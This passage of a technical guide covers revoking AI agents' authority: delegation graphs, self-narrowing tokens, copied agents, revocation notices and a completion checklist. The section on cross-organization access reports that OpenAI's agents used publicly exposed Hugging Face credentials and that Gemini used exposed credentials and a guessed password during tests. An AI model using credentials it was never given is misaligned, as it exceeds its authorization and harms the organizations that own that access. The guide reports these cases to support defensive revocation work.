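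| Delegation removed | Agents that should stop | Canceling the whole subtree | Canceling only within the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent → mail agent | None | Wrongly stops the mail and translation agents | Wrongly stops the mail and translation agents |
| Support agent → parcel agent | The parcel agent and the courier's agent | Stops both | Misses the courier's agent |

Revocation can stop agents that still have valid authority (*over-revocation*), which interrupts useful work, or miss agents that have lost it (*under-revocation*), which is a security failure. An administrator who has had problems with one may well choose a method that causes the other.

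### Two revocations at once

Suppose an alarm implicates both the support agent and the billing agent, and two employees each handle one. The first calculates the effect of removing the support agent's arrow to the mail agent, and finds that the mail agent still has authority through the billing agent. The second does the same for the billing agent's arrow, and finds that the mail agent still has authority through the support agent. Each result is correct by itself, but removing both arrows leaves the mail agent and the translation agent with no authority. If the employees simply combined their results, they would wrongly conclude that no other agent needs to stop.

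For a set of delegations R, the correct calculation removes all of them first:

T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without R).

The employees could also work one after the other, provided the second starts from the graph that the first has already changed.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 39,991 sets of two to four delegations in random graphs. Calculating the effect of removing each delegation separately and then combining the results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. They built the graphs with many shared agents, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Missing agents this way matters most during incident response, when a company is likely to remove several delegations at once.

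### Testing VERA on recorded workflows

To see how the methods behave with agent software, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. They turned the 500 recorded traces into signed delegation graphs and removed 1,960 delegations, one at a time.

In 320 of these cases, a shared agent still had authority from elsewhere. VERA always kept that agent running, while canceling the subtree always stopped it. Across all removals, subtree cancellation gave exactly the right result in only 35.7%, and canceling within one organization did so in 49.0%. Canceling within one organization missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organization.

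VERA was certain to score perfectly if its code worked, because its formula defined the right answer. The 20 runs of each combination were also deterministic repeats, so the 320 cases probably include only about 16 different ones. As a rough check on real software, Liu and colleagues extracted graphs from LangGraph applications on GitHub. Of the 18 graphs without loops, 8 contained an agent with more than one source of authority. The sample is small, but shared agents are common enough to plan for.

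VERA also lets a service check a revocation without contacting a central authority. Each agent's operator signs a list of the delegations the agent has accepted, so nobody can make an agent look cut off by leaving a surviving delegation out of the evidence. The verifier rejected all 260 attempts to do this in the replay. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the target took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signatures took about half a second. A service has to check the signatures only once per revocation, not on every request.

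But VERA doesn't deliver revocations. A service that hasn't received one will keep accepting the agent's requests, however exactly the revocation specifies its target. VERA also assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If the shop requires both the support agent and the billing agent to approve letters that promise money, removing either arrow should end that permission, but the formula would preserve it. An operator who signs contradictory records can also defeat the checks.

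### Tokens that agents narrow themselves

Some tokens let agents delegate authority without leaving a record at the issuer, and it is hard to calculate anything from a delegation graph that is missing those links. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, compares two ways of giving a sub-agent less authority than its parent. In *token exchange*, the parent asks the authorization server for a narrower token. This adds a delay, but the server has a record of every token and can revoke it. With a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, the parent narrows its own token without contacting anyone.

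The holder of a macaroon adds a restriction and computes a new signature from the restriction and the old signature. The support agent could take a token for writing to any customer, add "only the customer of order 1043", and pass the result to the mail agent. The mail agent receives only the new signature and can't work back to the old one, so it can add further restrictions but can't remove any. The service that finally receives the token can verify all the restrictions.

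This enforces least privilege well at each step, and it works when the authorization server is down. But the server has no record of the narrower tokens. If the shop revokes the support agent's access, nothing automatically carries that decision to services that check tokens offline, and the mail agent may already have passed a token on. South calls revocation in these systems "largely unsolved". According to Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, revoking a token that services check purely offline is "extremely hard or even impossible". They suggest three ways around the problem:

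| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Make tokens last about five minutes, so that agents have to renew them | Frequent renewals, and a revoked token may work until it expires |
| Have each token name the one it came from, and have the service check every token in the chain | A longer delay for each step in the chain |
| Publish a short cryptographic summary of all valid tokens, called an *accumulator*, and have each token carry proof that it is included | Complex cryptography, and services need an up-to-date summary |

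Each remedy reduces the independence that made the tokens attractive. Subramanian and Sengupta think an online check is worth the delay in most cases, but their proposal includes no measurements. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, a chain of four tokens adds 200 milliseconds. That delay is negligible for a refund but large for an agent that makes 100 requests a second.

Checking the chain suits the shop's problem well because once the shop revokes the support agent's token, every token made from it fails, including those the shop never knew about. The tokens that the billing agent gave the mail agent keep working because they were made from a different original token.

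South also recommends operation limits, in case revocation arrives late. If agents can narrow tokens themselves, the service has to count operations against the original token. For example, if the support agent gives three agents copies of a token that allows 10 letters, and the service counts each copy separately, the three agents can send 30 letters in total.

### Copied, replaced and restored agents

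Copying an agent can multiply its authority in the same way. Suppose the shop runs two copies of its support agent before Christmas, each with its own identity and the usual emergency cap of 5 refunds an hour. Together they can issue 10 refunds an hour. At the average refund of $50, the most the shop can lose in an hour doubles from $250 to $500.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own code, but its rules also make sense for ordinary upgrades and backups. In one example, an agent with permission to spend 100 units produces two successors. Each successor passes a check that it has no more authority than its predecessor, but together they can spend 200 units.

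Under these rules, the successors have to share the units the predecessor has not used. If it has used 25 of its 100 units, they get at most 75 between them. The system shuts out the predecessor in the same operation that activates the successors. If it did this in two steps, a crash in between could leave the old and new agents working at the same time.

Restoring an agent from a backup can also restore its old authority. If the shop replaces a faulty support agent with last week's version, the backup may contain a refresh token that is still valid, or a refund record that omits the latest refunds. Zhu and Wang treat the restored agent as a new one, even if its files are identical to the old version's. It needs a new authorization, and anything earlier versions spent still counts as spent.

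Each agent's identity also includes a list of its ancestors. When someone revokes an ancestor, the enforcement point refuses every agent that descends from it, including a copy that was switched off at the time. The copy doesn't need to be notified, because its next request will fail. A descendant can regain access only with a new grant from an independent source. This works only if every request passes through an enforcement point that has the current list of revoked agents. The shop can arrange that for its refund service but probably not for the courier's systems.

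Zhu and Wang's prototype made the intended decision in all 32 prepared cases. A simplified system that only revoked delegations got 23 right, and its mistakes included cases with copied authority, overlapping versions and restored backups. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the simplified system, so the comparison shows which situations a delegation graph can miss but doesn't measure how often they occur. Their design also allows each agent only one predecessor, so it can't handle an agent made by merging two others.

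### When to cut more than the exact target

If someone steals the mail agent's key, the shop has to revoke everything the mail agent holds, not just what one delegation gave it, because the thief can use the authority from both the support agent and the billing agent. Liu and colleagues accept this broader revocation for stolen keys. The shop should also cancel any authority the mail agent has passed on since the theft, because the thief may have been the one who passed it on. If the courier company loses control of its whole system, the shop should cut off all the courier's agents.

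However, if the person who authorized the support and billing agents moves to another job, revoking that person's authority and all authority derived from it would needlessly stop both agents. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) adds a *noncascading* revocation, which removes a user's right without automatically removing what that user granted to others. Before using it, the shop should name a new owner for the agents so that somebody remains responsible for them.

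Canceling the whole subtree also makes sense when the delegation graph is unknown. Suppose the shop can't tell whether the mail agent is still sending letters for a hijacked support agent. An hour without letters would cost $100, and an hour of fraudulent letters would cost $5,000. By the rule used earlier for the alarm, stopping the mail agent is cheaper if the chance of fraud is above 100/5,100, or about 2%. Once the register or the mail agent's log shows which letters the billing agent requested, the shop can reconnect the billing agent.

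## Reaching every system and confirming that access has ended

Suppose the shop's refund service has grown to four gateways, each with its own list of canceled tokens. After the shop revokes the support agent's token at the authorization server, each gateway keeps accepting it until the notice reaches its list. An employee who sees "revoked" on a screen knows only that the authorization server has recorded the decision.

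### How the notice travels

The main standard for passing on such notices is the Shared Signals Framework. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines a *transmitter*, which sends security events, and a *receiver*, which gets them over a connection called a *stream*. At the shop, the authorization server would be the transmitter, and a small program in front of the four gateways would be the receiver. The receiver requests certain types of event, and the transmitter sends the ones it supports. The transmitter can push each event to the receiver or hold it until the receiver collects it, which is called *polling*.

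Events can go missing even if the network works. On some streams, the receiver has to add each user or agent before it gets events about them, and the transmitter may accept that request but never send those events. The transmitter may also drop events while a stream is paused, and it keeps none while a stream is disabled. The shop should therefore check that its support agent is on the stream before it needs to revoke anything.

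*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events that correspond fairly well to the three ways of cutting back access.

| CAEP event | What it reports | Related action |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | A session is no longer valid | Revocation |
| Credential change | Someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential | Revocation |
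| Assurance level change | The user has switched to a stronger or weaker way of authenticating | Raising the authentication level |
| Token claims change | A detail in a token, such as a role, has a new value | Reducing permissions |
| Risk level change | The risk is now low, medium or high | None yet, but it can serve as an alarm |

A "token claims change" event includes the new value. A service that acts on it can apply reduced permissions at once, even if the agent's token still carries the old scope. An "assurance level change" event is less useful in an emergency, because it reports a change that has already happened and doesn't require stronger proof.

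CAEP covers "human or robotic users", which would include agents. But its list of credential types is mostly passwords, PINs, security keys and phones, with no entry for API keys, so two companies that want to exchange notices about API keys have to agree on their own type.

### What an acknowledgment proves

*Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) sets the rules for pushed events. The receiver checks that the event is authentic and meant for it, stores it, and replies with the code 202. It should reply immediately, before doing anything else with the event. The 202 therefore shows that the event is in storage, not that any gateway has acted on it. After acknowledging an event, the receiver can't count on the transmitter to send it again.

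Backman and colleagues point out that events "are not commands", so receivers may also ignore any that don't interest them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether a service must enforce an event or can treat it as information. The shop has to settle this with every company that receives its events.

The framework includes a test event that confirms a stream is working. It is worth sending regularly because months may pass between real revocations, and during that time a broken stream looks the same as an idle one. The test covers delivery to the receiver but not the connections from the receiver to the gateways.

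*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a more direct request, in which a security tool or a company's login provider asks an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. Under the older OAuth standard, the program has to supply the token it wants canceled. The server must cancel the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also cancel access tokens, but doesn't have to, because some services accept them without contacting the server.

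The authorization server replies with the code 204, which means that revocation has begun. It can later send the requester a "session revoked" event to confirm that revocation has finished, but this is also optional. Even that event comes from the authorization server, not from the services that accept the tokens.

The proposal is for people's accounts. An agent that works under its own identity can't log in again, so the shop would need its own rule for who may reinstate it. Someone could also misuse the request to log out large numbers of users. Parecki therefore recommends that the credential for sending it allow only that request, and only for the sender's own users.

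### How widely companies use these standards

The OpenID Foundation (2025) finalized the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP in September 2025, and said that Apple, IBM and Okta had already adopted them. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a commercial service that sends session revocations when certain details about an identity change. Support in Keycloak, an open-source login server, is still experimental.

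Products that support the standards may not handle the same events. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) is meant to fix this by setting minimum requirements. The July version covers session revocations, credential changes and changes in whether a device meets a company's rules, but a product doesn't have to support all three. It doesn't cover changes to token claims, so two products could both meet the profile and still be unable to pass on a reduction in permissions. The profile isn't final. The working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

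Global Token Revocation is much further from becoming a standard. Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. For now, the shop has to ask each supplier which notices it accepts and what it does with them.

### Six stages from decision to effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. Two of the researchers are independent, and the third works at Nanchang Hangkong University in China.

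| Stage | What has happened | Evidence at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The authorization server lists the token as revoked |
| C1, queued | The issuer has saved a signed notice for sending | The notice is in the outgoing queue |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed delivery | The authorization server has received a 202 |
| C3, stored | The receiver has verified and saved the notice | The notice is in the receiver's database |
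| C4, enforced | Every gateway has started refusing and returned a receipt | The shop has receipts from all four gateways |
| C5, effect prevented | No forbidden action took effect during a set period | The payment records show no new refunds from the agent |

For a revocation e, a list of gateways G and an observation period W, they define completion as

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W) for every gateway g in G.

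The formula leaves out the middle stages, C1 to C3, because they show only that the notice is on its way. Liu and colleagues prove that no evidence up to C3 can establish completion. For example, the shop could have identical records up to C3 on two afternoons. On one, all four gateways get the notice and refuse the agent. On the other, the link from the receiver to one gateway is down, and a refund goes out through that gateway.

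A program that reads only the records up to C3 must give the same answer for both afternoons. It will either wrongly report "complete" for the afternoon with the broken link or fail to confirm the revocation that worked. To confirm revocation reliably, it needs either evidence from the gateways and the payment records or a guarantee about how gateways behave when a notice doesn't arrive.

Receipts from every gateway are not enough to confirm that revocation is complete. A refund may have gone out before the last receipt arrived, or nobody may have checked the payment records. Liu and colleagues compared three rules on eight prepared cases, one of which was a completed revocation. Treating C3 as completion wrongly approved the other seven, and treating C4 as completion wrongly approved five of them. The full rule gave the correct result in all eight cases. The cases were designed to include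 these faults, so the counts don't show how often each rule would fail in practice.

The monitoring program gives one of four verdicts: complete, partial, indeterminate or violated. If a forbidden action has taken effect, the verdict stays "violated" even if a missing receipt arrives later.

### A delivered notice that half the gateways never got

To measure the effects of a missed notice, Liu and colleagues set up 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, and the others included the issuer, Keycloak, and two receivers that each passed notices to four gateways. In every round, they ended a session in Keycloak and then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call that got through created a file or a database record. They counted these files and records directly, so the results did not depend on what the gateways reported.

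They then introduced a fault by blocking the connections from one receiver to its four gateways. Notices still reached that receiver, and the gateways could still handle calls.

| Condition | Records at the affected receiver | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Notice acknowledged and stored, four gateway receipts | 0 of 225 |
| Receiver cut off from its gateways | Notice acknowledged and stored, no gateway receipts | 112 of 225 (49.78%) |
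| Connections restored | Notice still stored, four gateway receipts | 0 of 225 |

All 30 rounds gave these results, and so did 30 more on a separate set of 16 machines. The experiment shows that the delivery records can look perfect while half the gateways still accept the agent. It doesn't show how often such failures happen, and the 49.78% isn't an estimate of how many calls would get through in a real one, because the test assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the four gateways behind the blocked connections.

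Polling doesn't fix this fault, because the issuer no longer holds a pushed notice for collection once the receiver has acknowledged it. Someone has to see that the gateway receipts are missing and resend the notice.

Extra repair routes can help, but they require more messages. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues compared regular polling of a revocation log with pushed notices plus a separate repair route. With 20% of deliveries suppressed, polling let through about 51 outdated calls per gateway. Pushed notices with the repair route let through fewer than 1, but used about 8 messages per gateway instead of 6. With 50% suppressed, this combination still let through fewer than 2 calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages, above the limit of 8.1 they had set beforehand.

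They also ran a test with a live agent that used GPT-4.1 mini to work on ten file and database tasks. After the agent's first tool call, they revoked its access and waited until both receivers had stored the notice.

| Condition | Runs with further calls | Calls allowed | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal enforcement | 17 of 20 | 0 of 31 | 0 |
| Notice stored but not enforced | 18 of 20 | 344 of 344 | 145 |

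The two call counts aren't directly comparable, because an agent may stop early when refused but has reason to continue when its calls succeed. The agent also did poorly at its tasks, passing the benchmark's check in only 4 of 60 runs across all conditions. The test still adds to the experiment with fixed calls, because this agent saw each result and chose its next step. Under the fault, it kept changing files and records after its access had supposedly ended.

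### One missed gateway at the shop

Suppose the shop revokes the support agent's token as soon as the alarm goes off, when the agent still has time for 15 more refunds, but one of the four refund gateways misses the notice. If the gateways share requests evenly and the agent tries each refund once, the expected number that still pass is

15 × 1/4 = 3.75,

or about 4 refunds, worth a little under $200.

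But agents often retry after a failure. If each refund gets up to four attempts at randomly chosen gateways, the chance that it reaches the outdated gateway is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%, so about 10 of the 15 refunds would go out. A thief whose script finds the gateway that still accepts the token can send every request there and take up to $45,000 before the token expires, as much as if the shop had revoked nothing.

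### Refusing or continuing when the status is unknown

A gateway that loses contact with the issuer can refuse every request (*fail closed*) or keep applying the last permissions it received (*fail open*). Failing closed stops agents with valid credentials during an ordinary network fault, while failing open may let a revoked agent continue.

Refusing costs the shop less when the chance that the agent is harmful is above one in six, by the earlier rule for acting on an alarm. The chance is far lower on an ordinary day, so continuing makes sense on average. After an alarm about that agent, the chance may well be above one in six, and the gateway should refuse.

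However, the fault may be deliberate. A thief who knows that the gateways keep accepting requests when they lose contact with the issuer has a reason to block the connection. The harm a single request could do also matters. A gateway can let an agent look up delivery dates on an old permission for an hour without much risk, but it should never let an agent delete live storage on one.

Refusing requests can also substantially disrupt legitimate work. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, gateways that checked every request and refused when the check failed lost 20% of their availability for legitimate work, with 20% of deliveries suppressed. The checks also took 600 messages per gateway. Liu and colleagues don't recommend one policy for everyone. For high-impact work, they suggest pausing new calls until the gateway receipts arrive, checking each call with the issuer, or ending the affected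 tasks.

A time limit is a reasonable compromise for the shop. Each gateway could keep allowing refunds for 5 minutes after it last confirmed the agent's status, then refuse them until it reaches the issuer again. As with a 5-minute token, a script could still issue $5,000 in refunds in that time, so each gateway also needs a limit on how many refunds it allows. If each allows 2 while it is out of contact, the four gateways together allow at most 8, or $400 at the average refund amount.

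The time limit also provides a kind of guarantee that the proof about C3 doesn't rule out. If every gateway refuses refunds unless it has confirmed the status within the last 5 minutes, 5 minutes after the revocation each gateway has either detected the revocation or stopped accepting refunds. The confirmation has to come from the issuer's current record, because a receiver that missed the notice could keep confirming the old status. The absence of new notices on the stream doesn't count as confirmation either.

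### Access that only someone else can cancel

An organization can revoke only what it issued or controls. If the support agent has a login at the courier company, the shop has to ask the courier to cancel it. In the meantime, the shop can block its agent's connections to the courier, but that won't stop a thief from using a copied login on another computer.

| What the agent can use | Who can cancel it | What the shop can do itself |
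|---|---|---|
| A token from the shop's authorization server | The shop | Cancel it and collect the gateway receipts |
| A key from the payment company | The payment company | Delete it in the shop's account settings |
| A login at the courier company | The courier | Block the agent's connections and ask the courier to cancel the login |
| A password that a customer pasted into a message | The customer or the service it belongs to | Delete the message and warn the customer |
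| Another company's key, found in public | That company | Stop the agent and warn the company |

According to South, current OAuth frameworks work well for agents within one organization's systems but may be inadequate across several organizations. For example, an MCP server that connects an agent to an outside service often logs in to that service in its own custom way. Canceling the agent's access to the server doesn't cancel the server's login to the outside service.

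The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face illustrates this limit. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs it from reports by OpenAI and Hugging Face. Between July 10 and 13, OpenAI's agents used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials. Nobody had assigned these credentials to the agents, so even a perfect register of the agents' access would not have included them.

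OpenAI could stop its agents. It could also cancel credentials for its own systems, as it had after an earlier incident in June. But only Hugging Face could cancel the Hugging Face credentials, because OpenAI had neither issued them nor controlled the systems that accepted them. OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face, but it did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until July 19 and connected it to the breach a day later. By then, a week had passed since the agents last used the credentials.

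According to press reports that Raftari cites, Google's Gemini model similarly used exposed credentials at two outside organizations and a guessed password at a third during tests in May. Google had issued none of them, so it was up to those organizations to cancel the credentials and change the password.

In comments published by IT-Online, Nicolas Blank of the consultancy NBConsult advises companies to prepare to disable an agent's identity, revoke its tokens and contain the program. He says existing tools can do all of this. This is sound advice for a company's own systems, but disabling an agent's identity doesn't cancel a credential the agent has found elsewhere. Containing the program keeps the agent from using that credential. Raftari also recommends blocking unapproved credentials before an agent can log in with them.

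The shop should agree on emergency arrangements with the courier and the payment company in advance. Each agreement needs to name a contact who can cancel access at any hour, set a maximum response time, and describe what the other company will send, beyond an acknowledgment of the request, to confirm that access has ended.

### A checklist for declaring a revocation complete

The shop can use the following list after it has revoked its support agent's access:

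1. Write down what the revocation covers: the agent, its credentials, and every gateway and outside service that accepts them. The final verdict doesn't apply to any gateway missing from this list.
2. Confirm that the authorization server has recorded the revocation and refuses to issue the agent new tokens.
3. Get a receipt from each gateway that identifies this revocation and the time the gateway began enforcing it. The receiver's acknowledgment is not a substitute.
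4. Send a harmless test request through each gateway with the revoked token, and another with a working agent's token. The revoked token should fail and the other should succeed. If both fail, the gateway may simply be down.
5. Account for the work that services accepted before the revocation, including the refund queue, scheduled jobs and letters the mail agent is still writing.
6. Check that every agent that should have lost authority along with the support agent has stopped using it.
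7. Get confirmation from each outside company that it has canceled the access it controls. List any company that hasn't replied as unresolved.
8. Watch the payment records and outgoing mail for a period chosen in advance. At the shop, 45 minutes is a sensible minimum, because the old access token will have expired by then.
9. Have a named person record the verdict, the period it covers and the evidence. If a gateway receipt is missing, the verdict is "partial". If the receipts are there but nobody can check the payment records, it is "indeterminate". If a forbidden refund has gone out, it is "violated", and the shop has to recover the money as well as close the gap.
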